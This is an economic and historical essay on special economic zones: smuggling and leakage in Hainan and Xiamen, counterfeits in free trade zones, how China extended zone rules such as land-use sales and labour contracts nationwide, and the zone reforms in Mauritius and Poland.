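Guangdong granted Hainan some trading privileges in 1981, and the central government confirmed and widened them in 1983, as Funke explains in *Das Sonderverwaltungsgebiet Hainan* (1986). Hainan could approve its own imports of equipment and materials for farms and factories. It could also spend the foreign currency it kept on scarce consumer goods, including 17 products whose import Beijing otherwise controlled. These consumer goods were for the local market, tourists and people entitled to buy with money sent from abroad. The rules prohibited moving any of the imports to other parts of China.

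The island's officials then imported far more goods than it could use. By one count, they bought more than 89,000 cars, 2.86 million televisions and 252,000 video recorders (Michalk 1986, in the journal of the Royal Asiatic Society's Hong Kong branch). That is nearly one television for every two inhabitants.

Sources disagree about what the money bought. Michalk puts the cost of all three kinds of goods at more than $1.5 billion. A Hong Kong government paper in the FCO's *Relations between Hong Kong and China* (1985) gives $1.5 billion for vehicles alone, between January 1984 and March 1985. If the money bought only the 89,000 cars, they cost about $17,000 each. If it also paid for televisions at, say, $150 and recorders at $300, about $11,000 would be left for each car. Both car prices are believable, so they don't show which source is right. Michalk's broader list is perhaps more likely,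 since a short summary of a scandal known for its cars could easily leave out the televisions.

The Hong Kong paper puts this spending at about 43 times Hainan's original foreign exchange quota, which implies a quota of roughly $35 million. The island reportedly got the rest of its dollars from other local authorities, through deals that were not wholly legal. Local governments had only recently gained the right to keep and spend more of their foreign currency. Those with spare dollars could pass them to Hainan, which was allowed to import cars and could sell the cars to places that were not allowed to import them.

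Hainan could import cars and televisions, while most of China could not. That permission may have mattered more than the lower import duties to which Michalk attributes the profits. In Funke's account of the rules, the half-rate tax on consumer goods did not apply to cigarettes, wine or the 17 controlled products. If cars and televisions were among those 17, as seems likely, Hainan paid the full rate on them.

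By Funke's figures, Hainan resold goods worth about 3 billion yuan to the mainland at a profit. The island's entire agricultural output in 1984 was worth only 2.2 billion yuan. Hainan suddenly prospered that year at the expense of the mainland buyers, who paid for the goods in scarce foreign currency and also financed the island's profit.

It is less clear whether the officials knew they were breaking the law. In 1984 one of them said the very highest level had given permission to resell imports anywhere on the mainland. The profits were to pay for development, so that the island would no longer need money from the finance ministry. Guangdong's party secretary later called these profits illegal. Funke notes that official statements had contradicted one another, at least for a time. The written ban on resale was clear enough, but officials who had heard otherwise from above might reasonably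 have thought it no longer applied.

The sea around Hainan should have been harder to cross unnoticed than the hills behind Shenzhen. But the goods did not have to cross it unnoticed, because the People's Liberation Army helped ship them to the mainland. (Hainan has a customs border again, and the newspaper 重庆商报 (2025) counts 64 anti-smuggling posts along its coast.)

In mid-1985 the authorities announced that Hainan had exceeded its special rights, and in July Lei Yu, the head of its government, lost his post. Michalk reports that Beijing also prosecuted officials and strictly limited funds for joint ventures and technology imports, which penalised the kind of development those rights were meant to encourage.

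Beijing had wider reasons to act. China's foreign exchange reserves fell from $14.4 billion at the end of 1984 to $10.85 billion six months later. The four SEZs and Hainan accounted for $1.4 billion of the country's $6.41 billion trade deficit in the first half of 1985, or about 22 per cent, far more than their share of the population. But most of the deficit arose elsewhere. Local authorities across China were using their new freedom to import, and sealing the zones' borders would not have stopped them.

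### Xiamen and the price of an official

Xiamen, a port in Fujian province, was one of the four original SEZs. In the 1990s it was the base of the businessman Lai Changxing, whose Yuanhua Group ran one of the largest smuggling operations in China's history. Lai fled to Canada in 1999. Canada sent him back in 2011, and a Xiamen court sentenced him to life in prison in 2012.

The court found that Lai's ring had smuggled 27.4 billion yuan worth of goods between December 1995 and May 1999, including cigarettes, cars, refined oil, vegetable oil and textile materials, reported Shine, a Shanghai news site. The ring evaded nearly 14 billion yuan in taxes and bribed 64 officials with 39.12 million yuan, according to Shine's *Lai Changxing sentenced to life for smuggling, bribery*.

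News reports give very different totals in dollars, partly because of exchange rates. Shine's figure of $4.35 billion is the court's total converted at the 2012 exchange rate, while the $3.3 billion in the Taipei Times (2012) matches the 1990s rate. Exchange rates can't explain the $10 billion that Radio Free Asia's *Most Wanted Smuggler Gets Life* attributes to earlier official media reports. Those reports may have covered more people or a longer period than the verdict on Lai.

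According to the court's figures, the ring evaded about 51 yuan of tax for every 100 yuan of goods and paid 0.28 yuan in bribes for every 100 yuan of tax it evaded. The proven bribes in Xiamen therefore came to about 0.14% of the value of the goods. In the television example, a trader would have paid up to 10% of the selling price for safe passage, a share up to about 70 times as large.

Bribing officials probably cost somewhat more than the court's figure, which included only what prosecutors could prove. Lai also bought goodwill in ways that are hard to value. Time reports that he bought a former premier's Mercedes limousine at a state auction and used it to drive favoured contacts around Xiamen. However, the cost of bribes per shipment may really have been low, because a senior protector can get many junior officers to ignore smuggling. The Taipei Times reports that a deputy police minister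 received a suspended death sentence in the scandal.

The zone's contribution is less clear. Channels TV's *China jails smuggling kingpin Lai for life* (2012) places the crimes in the Xiamen SEZ, but the court described a ring that cheated customs inspectors to import goods, which does not depend on any zone privilege. A trader who brings oil ashore without declaring it evades the same tax at any port. Xiamen's special status may have attracted trade and money that the ring could hide among, but the case is better evidence about corrupt customs control than about zones.

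### Missing motors and fake goods

Outside China, the usual concern about an export processing zone is that duty-free materials will end up in local shops. A factory with permission to import these materials doesn't need to smuggle them into the zone from abroad, and only has to account for what it fails to export.

In the earlier example, each motor the fan factory imports costs $100 and would normally owe $30 in duty. If the factory imports 10,000 motors and breaks 2 per cent of them but reports breaking 5 per cent, it can sell 300 good motors outside the zone and evade $9,000 in duty. A fence makes this harder because the firm has to get the motors through the gate. A bonded factory has no shared gate with a customs post that every lorry must pass, so officers rely more on the accounts, as they had to throughout Mauritius. They can limit how much waste a firm may claim, but a limit generous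 enough for honest firms with old machines lets other firms overstate their waste and sell the extra motors.

Some domestic sales aren't leakage. Firms in American foreign-trade zones, for example, can have a duty advantage when they sell to American shops, but the zones' rules deliberately allow this.

The best-known international estimate concerns counterfeit goods. *Trade in Counterfeit Goods and Free Trade Zones*, a 2018 study by the OECD and the European Union's intellectual property office (EUIPO), examines whether economies with more zones export more fakes. It uses "free trade zone" broadly to mean areas with lower taxes and lighter customs control. Its data come from half a million customs seizures worldwide, according to Just Style's *Free trade zones used to traffic counterfeit goods*.

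The researchers used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with others, to relate the value of an economy's fake exports to its zones. Each additional zone was associated with 5.9 per cent more fake exports on average, according to slides published by the EUIPO (2018). Fake exports rose by 0.29 per cent when the number of firms in zones rose by 1 per cent, and by 0.21 per cent when the number of workers rose by 1 per cent.

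The OECD's director for public governance called this clear evidence that criminals use zones to traffic fakes. Criminals surely do, but the regression can't show how many fakes a country would have exported without its zones. Governments often create zones while their countries' factories and ports are expanding, which increases trade of every kind. Seizures are also an imperfect measure of smuggling, since customs officers find more where they look harder, and they may well look harder at cargo from zones. The 5.9 per cent figure also can't be applied repeatedly, because compounding it over a hundred zones would mean about 300 times as many fakes.

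Unlike Shenzhen's televisions, a counterfeit handbag shipped from a zone to Europe crosses the first line and does not leak into the domestic market. The study therefore provides evidence about how closely anyone supervises business inside a zone, but little about the second line.

Zones are only one channel for counterfeit goods. The OECD's newest estimate, *Global trade in fake goods reached USD 467 billion* (2025), still lists them among the businesses and services that need to cooperate against misuse. But about 65 per cent of seizures now involve small parcels and mail, which a counterfeiter can send from an ordinary post office.

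### Does a richer zone leak more?

The motive to move goods across a zone's border depends on the difference between the two sides. That difference can be very large even for a poor zone, if the zone has a valuable permit. Hainan had little industry, but it had the right to import goods that mainland buyers could not import themselves. Goods came to the island because of that right and soon left for the mainland.

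The counterfeit study also suggests that leakage grows less than proportionally with zone size. If its estimates held over a large change, doubling the number of workers in an economy's zones would be associated with only about 16 per cent more counterfeit exports. This is weak support, though, because the study compares whole economies and covers a different kind of trade.

Events in 1985 allow a rough test of the price gap. In March, China raised its duties on televisions, cars and other consumer goods. Four months later it added a new import tax of 20 to 80 per cent, and the central government stressed that the zones and Hainan were not exempt. Business China's *China's New Import Tariffs (selected list) and Import Regulatory Taxes* (1985) inferred from the short interval that the March increase had failed to curb imports, especially in the zones and Hainan.

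The television example suggests why it might have failed. Suppose the government adds 70 percentage points to the duty but leaves the zone exempt. The inland price rises to 1,700 yuan, the trader still pays 600 yuan in the zone, and the profit on each set goes up from 512 to 890 yuan. If the increase also applies in the zone, the profit falls slightly, to 470 yuan. A higher tariff makes leakage more profitable unless it also applies in the zone. This fits what happened in 1985, although it can't prove the cause. China was also freezing most trading enterprises' foreign exchange accounts and delaying payments abroad, and the full duty may already have applied to some of Hainan's imports.

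Local officials' involvement, along with the price gap, helps explain who succeeded in moving the goods. In Hainan the authorities issued the import permits, ran the trade and expected to spend the profits. In Xiamen a private firm bought the officials' cooperation. More checkpoints would have made little difference in either place unless someone outside the local government controlled them.

Shenzhen's fence had a limited effect for a similar reason. Guangdong relaxed control of the second line considerably in 1987 and tightened it again in 1988. Between June and October 1988, the president of a court in the inland city of Luoyang spent 1.91 million yuan meant for a new courthouse on 12 smuggled cars from Shenzhen. The party gave him a serious disciplinary warning. Another official made 195,000 yuan by reselling three vehicles.

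A larger price gap also leaves more money for bribing guards. The four years of smuggling in Xiamen show that officials may accept only a small share of that money. But these cases are famous because the leaks were enormous and the authorities eventually exposed them. A zone with an equally large price gap and honest inspectors would not have produced a scandal, so we can't tell from these cases how often good guards prevent smuggling.

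In 1985 Beijing strengthened the border guard and also cut the share of foreign currency earnings that enterprises in the SEZs could keep, from as much as 70 per cent to 30 per cent. In the television example, a trader who can no longer get dollars at the official rate and has to buy them on the black market makes 200 yuan less on every set, regardless of how well the border is guarded.

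## How did the rules of China's zones spread to the rest of the country?

Between 1984 and 2018, the rules of China's zones spread in two ways. The government kept extending some of the zones' privileges to new places, which mostly created more boundaries within the country. It also turned a few rules first tried in the zones, such as allowing the sale of land-use rights, into national law, which made the zones and the rest of the country more alike.

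| Year | Step | Kind of opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Fourteen coastal cities open to foreign investment | More zones, with weaker privileges |
| 1985 | The government concentrates on four of the fourteen | None (a partial retreat) |
| 1988 | Hainan becomes a province and an SEZ | One more zone, covering a whole island |
| 1990 | Shanghai starts developing its Pudong district | One more zone, under another name |
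| 1992 | Inland provincial capitals get terms like the coastal cities' | More zones |
| 2001 | China joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Extension of rules |
| 2008 | A single 25 per cent income tax for companies | Part extension, part withdrawal of privileges |
| 2010 | The Shenzhen zone grows to cover the whole city | Enlarging the zone |
| 2018 | The State Council abolishes Shenzhen's second line | Removing the border |

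### Fourteen cities, then four

Deng Xiaoping toured Shenzhen and Zhuhai in the last week of January 1984 and Xiamen in early February, according to China Daily's *Today in History* (2011). He wrote an inscription for Shenzhen saying that its experience proved the zone policy correct. On 24 February, he proposed to a few senior leaders that China open more ports, such as Dalian and Qingdao, which would have policies similar to the zones' without being called special economic zones (Deng, *Make a Success of Special Economic Zones and Open More Cities*, 1984).

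As evidence of success, Deng said that builders in Shenzhen finished a storey every couple of days, public order had reportedly improved, and people who had secretly left for Hong Kong were coming back. The published excerpt of the talk does not mention exports, which were only a fifth of Shenzhen's imports the year before.

A conference in Beijing from 26 March to 6 April studied Deng's remarks, according to the history website Our China Story (2025), and that same month the government decided to open 14 coastal cities and Hainan. The cities could offer foreign investors fewer concessions than the zones. Every foreign investor in a zone paid 15 per cent income tax, even on a hotel. In the cities, only productive enterprises could get that rate, and projects outside the cities' new development districts usually also had to be technologically advanced or cost more than $30 million. Foreign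 ventures in both could import machinery duty-free, but only the zones had the same exemption for consumer goods.

The cities also gained the power to approve foreign-funded projects without asking Beijing. Shanghai and Tianjin could approve projects of up to $30 million, Dalian and Guangzhou up to $10 million, and the rest up to $5 million.

The 14 cities produced 23 per cent of China's industrial output and 40 per cent of its exports in 1984, so opening them was much more than another small trial. All had been treaty ports, which China opened to foreign trade under pressure in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Not calling the cities "special economic zones" was probably good politics, since critics already compared the zones with the old foreign concessions.

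In February 1985 the government also opened three coastal regions around the Yangtze delta, the Pearl River delta and Xiamen. Wang Dacheng's *Coastal Open Economic Areas* (1985), an editor's note in a Beijing magazine, welcomed this as new momentum for the policy. But foreign exchange reserves were falling fast, and the Hainan vehicle affair had just shown how local officials could abuse import privileges. In July the government announced that it would concentrate on Dalian, Tianjin, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The other ten cities stayed open, but Beijing scaled down their infrastructure projects and reimposed some financial controls.

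The choice of cities made commercial sense. Foreign investors agreed to put $1,717 million into the 14 cities in 1985, and only $263 million of it, about 15 per cent, was for the other ten. (These figures cover the whole year, so the retreat itself may have scared off some investors in the ten.)

Deng's tone also changed. In *Reform and Opening To the Outside World Are A Great Experiment*, on 29 June, Deng (1985) called Shenzhen an experiment and said it would be some time before anyone knew whether China was doing the right thing there. That is hard to reconcile with his inscription 17 months earlier, which said that Shenzhen had already proved the policy correct. Foreign observers wondered whether he had changed his mind. In August, in *Special Economic Zones Should Shift Their Economy From A Domestic Orientation*, Deng (1985) replied that the policy was correct and the zones were an experiment,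 and that he saw no contradiction. But he added that Shenzhen would not truly be a special economic zone until its economy was export-oriented.

The government expanded the Shenzhen trial in 1984 after the country's most powerful leader declared it a success. There was no settled finding that it had worked, and the argument about its results came afterwards.

### From Hainan to a single tax rate

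By the end of the 1980s Shenzhen's industry and exports had improved, and reformers were again describing it as a testing ground for the whole country. In 1988 the government separated Hainan from Guangdong and made it a province and an SEZ, only three years after dismissing the head of Hainan's government. The government then turned to Pudong, the mostly undeveloped side of Shanghai across the river from the old centre. In *Remarks Made During An Inspection Tour of Shanghai*, Deng (1991) admitted that China was late in developing the city. He said the government had chosen the first four zones mainly for their geography, such as Shenzhen's border with Hong Kong, and had overlooked Shanghai's intellectual advantages.

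Deng toured the south again early in 1992, and that year the government offered inland provincial capitals much the same terms as the coastal cities. The privileges then gave any one place less of an advantage, because a manufacturer that could get a low tax rate in dozens of cities no longer had much reason to choose Shenzhen for its taxes.

WTO entry in December 2001 changed the rules for ordinary firms throughout China. Under the accession terms, China had three years to let any enterprise in the country import and export most goods. It had previously rationed this right, and access to it had made places like Shenzhen and Hainan attractive to traders. The terms did not abolish zones, but they required China to charge normal import duties when foreign goods moved from a zone into the rest of the country, which implied continued checks on those goods.

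The tax change of 2008 is often described as the end of special treatment for foreign firms, but it moved both sides of the boundary. An ordinary Chinese company had faced a rate of 33 per cent, while firms in the Shenzhen zone paid 15 per cent. The Enterprise Income Tax Law set one rate of 25 per cent and, as Gu and colleagues note, gradually phased out the old zone rates. On a profit of 1 million yuan, the ordinary company's tax fell by 80,000 yuan and the zone firm's eventually rose by 100,000. On these rates, slightly more than half of the gap closed because the zone lost its privilege. (By then many foreign firms outside the original zones had concessions of their own, so fewer companies faced the full gap than the rates suggest.)

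### The fence that stayed

In 2010 the State Council enlarged the Shenzhen zone to cover the whole city. It did so because the city's two halves had developed unevenly, the old zone was short of space, and Shenzhen had to apply two legal regimes in one city. The outer districts gained a smaller tax advantage than they would have in the 1980s, because the 2008 law was already ending the low tax rate.

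From 1 July 2010 the special zone covered both sides of the fence, so the same zone rules applied on each side. The fence had also lost most of its use in controlling entry once people could cross with just an identity card, but the government kept it as a transitional arrangement.

By 2013 about 1.1 million vehicles and 5 million people passed through the checkpoints each day, an average of more than 300,000 people at each one. Gu and colleagues record that residents called the Meilin checkpoint a place even heroes found hard to pass. The Shenzhen Municipal Government reports that it studied the line in 2012 and recommended abolishing it as soon as possible, because the line obstructed traffic and made roads and bus routes harder to plan.

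The State Council approved the abolition on 6 January 2018, at Guangdong's request. Crews had already demolished much of the barrier by then. *Bring down that wall*, a report by Leng in the South China Morning Post, dates the demolition to two years before the decision, though some checkpoints lasted longer.

### Selling the use of land

Two rules show how the second route worked. The first concerns land, which in 1979 the state assigned to its own units free of charge. On December 31 of that year, Shenzhen's construction commission signed a contract with a Hong Kong investor. The city would supply the land, the investor would supply the money, and they would share the profits. Qiao (2015) traces the rule from that contract onward in *The Politics of Chinese Land*.

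In December 1980 the commission signed its first contract for a land-use fee, at HK$5,000 per square metre for 30 years. A 1981 regulation extended the fees to domestic investors. Because the fees were fixed, the city couldn't find out who would pay most for a site. It also faced a legal obstacle, since the 1982 constitution, as Zhu (1994) quotes it, forbade any organisation or individual to "appropriate, buy, sell, or lease land".

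Shenzhen officials studied how the government of Hong Kong, where land also belonged to the state, sold long leases to developers. They borrowed the distinction between owning land and having the right to use it. Qiao reports that one official searched the works of Marx and Engels page by page for an answer to Marxist objections. He found a passage in which Engels says that abolishing private landownership does not require abolishing rent, only transferring it to society. The state could then keep ownership of the land and sell the right to use it for 50 years.

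Shenzhen's party leadership discussed a plan for land auctions, tenders and negotiated sales in May 1987, and in November the State Council approved land trials in Shenzhen, Guangzhou and elsewhere. On 1 December Shenzhen auctioned the right to use an 8,588-square-metre housing plot. Bidding opened at 2 million yuan, 44 firms took part, and a local state developer won at 5.25 million. Leaders from Beijing and the mayors of 17 cities watched, according to the Shenzhen Municipal Government's *First land auction in New China* (2023).

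The national law changed quickly after that:

- On 29 December 1987 the provincial legislature adopted the Guangdong Provincial People's Congress' *Regulations of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Land Management* (1988), which came into force five days later.
- On 12 April 1988 the National People's Congress amended the constitution so that land-use rights could change hands.
- On 29 December 1988 its standing committee amended the Land Administration Law to match.
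- On 19 May 1990 the State Council issued interim regulations for selling and transferring the use of urban state land anywhere in China.

The auction contradicted the constitution, but the State Council, China's cabinet, had approved the trial in one city the month before. Qiao calls the auction public defiance of the law, though it was hardly defiance of the government. The legislature changed the constitutional rule within five months.

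Other cities had a strong motive to copy this reform, because land sales gave them money for roads and drains. In 1989 the central government demanded 40 per cent of the proceeds. Cities hid their revenue and threatened to stop the reform, and in 1990 the finance ministry agreed to return the central share to them. By the end of 1993 the central government had given up its claim to a share.

The rule spread to cities but not to villages. A village that wanted to turn fields into housing had to let the city requisition the land first, usually at a low price, and the city then sold the right to use it. Qiao argues that city governments became the main obstacle to extending the reform to villages because they had gained so much from it in the cities.

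### Ending the job for life

Labour contracts took longer to spread and met more resistance. Biddulph's *One Law to Rule Them All* begins with Shenzhen's labour rules of 1980. Deng and Liu Shaoqi had already included contract employment in a reform programme in the 1960s, before the Cultural Revolution put an end to it, according to Josephs's *Labor Reform in the Workers' State* (1988). The proposal was revived in the zone's new factories, where workers had no lifetime jobs to lose.

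In 1983 the labour ministry issued a notice encouraging trials of labour contracts outside the zones. Four sets of State Council regulations on contracts, hiring, dismissal and unemployment insurance took effect on 1 October 1986. They required state enterprises to put all new employees on contracts but let existing workers keep their old job security, which made the change easier to accept. As a result, new and existing workers in the same factory could have very different rights.

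Josephs interviewed officials, managers and workers between 1985 and 1987 and found that local labour officials and factory managers were reluctant to introduce labour contracts. They expected higher turnover, unemployment and unrest, and workers often supported them. Josephs contrasts their reluctance with the central government's open statements that it meant to attack job security. Mayors had more reason to sell land, which raised money for their budgets, than to enforce labour contracts, which might provoke protests.

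By the early 1990s China had separate labour rules for state, foreign, private and village firms. The Labour Law of 5 July 1994 brought them under one framework, after some 30 drafts and more than a decade of debate. From 1 January 1995, it made a written contract the basis of employment in every kind of enterprise. The law kept a little of the old system by letting workers who had been with the same employer for ten years ask for a contract with no end date, if both sides agreed to extend the existing contract (National People's Congress, 1994). Biddulph attributes the final push to pass the law to labour unrest and a series of workplace disasters in 1993, so the zones' results had little to do with the timing.

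### From point to surface

"Point to surface" is the Chinese practice of trying a policy in a few places and then spreading it nationally. The best-known account of it, *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008) by the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, uses the term "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials supply ideas and try them out, but senior leaders decide which trials may go ahead and which become national policy.

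Tsai and Lin (2022), in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, break the process into steps. Leaders study foreign practice, gather information and choose model sites, then bring officials from elsewhere to learn from them. Special committees push the policy through the bureaucracy, and then the central government issues regulations. The land reform closely followed most of these steps, with Hong Kong as the foreign practice and the 17 mayors as the visiting officials. The titles of the laws also fit, as the national labour rules of 1986 were called "provisional" and the land rules of 1990 "interim", which let the government legislate for the whole country while still calling the policy a trial.

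Heilmann thinks pilots produced major change in China despite strong political opposition. A reformer who proposes a national law must first win the argument in Beijing. A trial in a remote town needs only a powerful sponsor, and opponents may tolerate it because it's small and can be stopped. If it goes reasonably well, the sponsor can point to new tall buildings when arguing for wider reform, and local officials have a stake in keeping the policy. In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, a working paper on the reform of state enterprises, Heilmann adds that pilots changed how managers and bureaucrats behaved and gradually weakened entrenched interests.

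Deng kept quiet in 1982 when Chen Yun circulated his warning about foreign concessions. Two years later he visited Shenzhen, publicly praised what he saw, and had a plan for other ports within a month. Shenzhen had given him an answer to the zones' critics that he didn't have in 1982.

But on this reading, the pilots were less like experiments. The trial's sponsor also judged its results, and he declared it a success before the trade figures could support that conclusion. Bad results did help stop the expansion in 1985. This evidence suggests that officials were better at noticing when a spreading policy had gone wrong than at waiting for proof before spreading it. Heilmann's account relies mainly on case histories. Wang and Yang later assembled data on the pilots themselves in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021).

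Heilmann also argues that pilots worked well where political elites could benefit from new private and foreign business, but largely failed to provide social goods, which need strict enforcement and public pressure. The land and labour reforms show some of this difference. Cities quickly learned to sell land, while contract workers often went without the protections the Labour Law promised.

Beijing has also taken more of the lead over local governments. Tsai and Lin find that under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, the central government usually sets the direction first and local governments adapt it. In a campaign for start-ups that began in 2014, for example, Fujian focused on attracting young Taiwanese entrepreneurs and Guangdong on high-technology firms, each in line with central instructions. Some scholars cited by Tsai and Lin think the role of local governments was always exaggerated.

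### Lobbying, Deng, trade partners and leakage

Several other explanations compete with Heilmann's or fill gaps in it. One is that provinces without zones saw what Guangdong had and demanded the same. Leaders of six coastal provinces and regions attended the 1984 conference, as did officials from eight of the cities that soon opened. Deng had named only two ports, but the list grew to 14 within about six weeks, which suggests that people asked for their own cities to be included. The attendance list doesn't settle the matter, though, because Qinhuangdao, Lianyungang and Nantong were also chosen, and Our China Story does not mention their provinces, Hebei and Jiangsu, as attending.

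The evidence of local demand is firmer for later years. Cities fought the central government over land revenue and won. Herlevi (2017) describes how Beijing turned against development zones in the 2000s, gave the land ministry more power and cracked down on local officials, but zones were appearing across China again by the end of the decade. Local governments clearly wanted zones even when the centre didn't, which explains why the number of zones grew. It doesn't explain the 2008 tax law, since no zone would have lobbied to lose its 15 per cent rate.

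Deng's visits explain the timing of two steps well. The 1984 conference met to study his remarks, and the 1992 opening of the interior came within months of his second tour. In October 1992 the party congress adopted the "socialist market economy" as its goal, which gave national reforms such as the Labour Law a political basis they had lacked. But the government retreated in 1985 even though Deng supported the zones throughout that year, and he died in 1997, before the last four steps in the table.

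Trade partners mattered most around 2001. In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, Heilmann, the main theorist of pilots, concedes that decades of trials prepared China for broad reform but that outside shocks, the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 and the WTO negotiations, finally triggered it. Years of successful trials may therefore not be enough to make a government extend a rule. WTO membership is a weaker explanation for the 2008 tax law, because WTO rules mainly restrict governments from treating foreign firms worse than their own, and China had been treating many foreign firms better.

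The last explanation, that leakage made separation pointless, does not fit what Beijing did in the 1980s. The reasoning is that if inland buyers can get duty-free televisions anyway, the government loses the revenue and still has to pay the guards, so it might as well cut the tariff. But after the scandals of 1985, Beijing cut the amount of foreign currency that zone firms could keep, and the following April it put Shenzhen's fence into full operation.

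Rural land followed a similar course. Qiao reports that in the early 1980s even central government agencies were renting and buying village buildings, although the law banned such deals. The government responded by creating a national land bureau and tightening control. Farmers later built a huge illegal housing market, which Qiao credits with moving policy in their favour. Widespread evasion may therefore change the rules eventually, but in this case it took decades.

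Keeping the zone separate eventually caused too many problems for Shenzhen. Between 2010 and 2018, the city and the State Council cited congestion, lack of space and the difficulty of running one city under two sets of laws, but not smuggling.

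## Which other countries extended zone rules to the whole economy?

Mauritius, Poland and Ireland each gave firms throughout the country at least some of the treatment zone firms already had. Taiwan and South Korea did something similar more slowly by cutting national tariffs until firms gained little from being in a zone. None of the five had a barrier through the middle of a city like Shenzhen's second line, and they made the changes mostly by revising tax laws and tariff schedules.

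### Mauritius

The 1970 Act let a factory anywhere on Mauritius get export processing status and import its materials duty-free. Tariffs protected factories that sold to the local market, and still averaged 29 per cent before the reforms of the 2000s. Two clothing firms on the same street could therefore face different rules if one exported its shirts and the other sold them locally.

Mauritius ended its export processing zone (EPZ) scheme in 2006. *Assessment and recommendations*, a chapter in the OECD's investment review of the country, describes how a flat 15 per cent tax on personal and company income replaced the 25 per cent rate and most tax holidays and credits. The repeal of the Industrial Expansion Act ended the separate status of EPZ firms. In the OECD's view, this gave the whole economy the favourable taxes and regulations that only the EPZ had enjoyed. The average tariff fell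 to 13 per cent during the same period. Another 2006 law amended 26 others to make registering a business easier, and by 2008 registration took 6 days instead of 46.

Exporters also generally had to start paying VAT on imports like other businesses and claiming refunds later. The change took effect on 1 October 2006 under that year's Finance Act, according to *VAT on Supplies Made to Export Enterprises* (2006), a circular from the Mauritius Revenue Authority (MRA). If VAT is 15 per cent and refunds take three months, a factory that imports $1 million of cloth a month always has about $450,000 tied up at the tax office. The MRA promised faster refunds to firms that filed electronically, owed no tax and kept proper records, and some goods remained exempt or zero-rated.

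The success of the EPZ does not explain why the reform came in 2006. The OECD credits the scheme, together with preferential access to foreign markets, with sparking the island's economic take-off. But the scheme was 36 years old by 2006, and the government could have extended the rules much earlier if success had been enough.

The loss of trade preferences fits the timing better. Mauritian exports had entered Europe and the United States on favourable terms, but by the mid-2000s that advantage was shrinking fast. The worldwide system of textile quotas, which had held back Chinese competitors, ended in January 2005. The island was also running out of idle workers for the scheme to employ, so the government had less reason to favour exporters over other employers.

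But a government that was losing its export markets might just as easily have given exporters more privileges. This one didn't, partly because it wanted simpler taxes. A single rate for everybody leaves no room for a special export rate, and the same government was rewriting business procedures to give officials less discretion. Most likely, the trade shock forced some kind of reform and the wish for simpler taxes determined which kind. However, the OECD's account, written almost two decades later, is better evidence of what the government did than of which argument persuaded ministers.

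Foreign investment rose quickly after the reform, and growth recovered between 2006 and 2008. So many laws changed at once that nobody can say how much of this came from ending the EPZ. Businesses are also treated a little less equally now than they were just after the reform. More than half of recent foreign investment has gone into residential property, which has its own incentive schemes, and the OECD notes that the government is again offering businesses generous incentives.

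### Poland

Poland created its zones under an Act of October 1994, when unemployment was the country's biggest economic problem. A firm with a zone permit paid no income tax, up to a limit, on the business the permit covered, so the boundary of a Polish zone mattered mainly for tax purposes.

By the end of 2016, firms in Poland's 14 zones held 2,263 permits and employed 332,100 people, according to Obserwator Finansowy's *Overhaul of the special economic zones in Poland*. The same article reports that 225,500 jobs were created over two decades, so about a third of the total were probably jobs that firms already had.

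The government changed this system because the zones covered 0.08 per cent of Poland, and an investor who wanted to build anywhere else had to get a boundary moved, which could take 20 months. The investor wrote to the company that managed the zone, which drafted a new boundary and sent it to the development ministry. Officials checked the draft and consulted other ministries, then the cabinet discussed it and the prime minister signed it.

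The zones had nevertheless spread widely. Rada Ministrów's *Informacja o realizacji ustawy o specjalnych strefach ekonomicznych* (2026), the Polish cabinet's latest yearly report on them, lists zone land in 185 towns and 310 other municipalities, an average of about 46 hectares in each. The zone named after Mielec, in the south-east, had a branch in Szczecin, at the opposite corner of the country. Privately owned land could join a zone only if the project planned for it met certain conditions. In effect, the zones were often extended to where investors were, which took up to 20 months of paperwork each time.

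The zones also had a closing date. In 2008 the government postponed it to the end of 2020, and in 2013 to the end of 2026. A firm that arrived in 2017 could use its exemption for only nine years, and later arrivals would have less time. Instead of postponing the date a third time, ministers decided to attach the relief to the investment, wherever it was, for a fixed number of years.

*Projekt ustawy o wspieraniu nowych inwestycji* (Rada Ministrów, 2018), the Polish government's bill, went to parliament on 26 February 2018 and became the Act of 10 May 2018. Parliament took about two and a half months to rewrite the system for the whole country, far less time than moving one zone boundary could take.

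The Act covers only new investments, such as a new factory or an extension to an old one, and investors have to apply for the tax relief. It therefore did less than turn all of Poland into a special economic zone, though it is often summed up that way. *Polish Investment Zone*, a guide from the state investment agency PAIH, sets out the conditions. A large company must spend at least 100 million złoty where unemployment is well below the national average, but only 10 million in the worst-affected districts. It must also earn points for things like research, green energy or well-qualified jobs. The relief is limited to a share of the project's cost, so a large company that spends 100 million złoty in a region with a 40 per cent limit can avoid up to 40 million in tax. European Union rules on regional aid set these limits, and in much of the area around Warsaw the limit is zero.

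The Act made the zone's incentives available throughout Poland, but an established company that isn't expanding gets nothing from it. The Mauritian flat rate applied to such companies automatically.

The change brought in more small and medium-sized companies. In 2017 they had about one zone project in five. Polish companies of that size have received 64 per cent of the approvals under the new Act, according to *Ocena skutków regulacji* (Ministerstwo Rozwoju i Technologii, 2026), the development ministry's assessment of its latest amendment. Their projects are small, though, and account for only 16 per cent of the planned investment.

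Before the reform, the ministry forecast €27.9 billion of investment and 158,300 new jobs by 2027. By the end of 2025 it had approved 3,700 projects, of which 80.8 per cent were still active. Investors in the active projects had promised about 110 billion złoty (roughly €25 billion), close to the forecast, but only about 35,000 jobs. Obserwator Finansowy had doubted the jobs forecast from the start, because factories were automating.

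These totals count what firms promised in return for tax relief, and some would have built the same factories without it. In the ministry's survey, 90 per cent of responding firms said they would recommend the scheme, but that doesn't help much in judging how many would have built anyway, because firms that have just received a tax exemption could be expected to like it.

Officials clearly thought the zones had worked, which is a good reason to keep the tax relief but not in itself a reason to remove the boundary. Part of the zones' original purpose had also disappeared, since unemployment was below 7 per cent by 2017 and the government had already asked zone companies to help employers find trained workers. The slow procedure and the closing date better explain why Poland changed the system when it did.

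### What happens to Poland's old permits

The zones continued for eight years after the reform. Officials issued the last permit in June 2019, but existing permits stayed valid. At the end of 2025, firms still held 1,830 permits and employed almost 356,700 people. That was 12,200 fewer than a year earlier, mainly because firms that had used up their relief gave up their permits and dropped out of the statistics, though many of their factories are still running.

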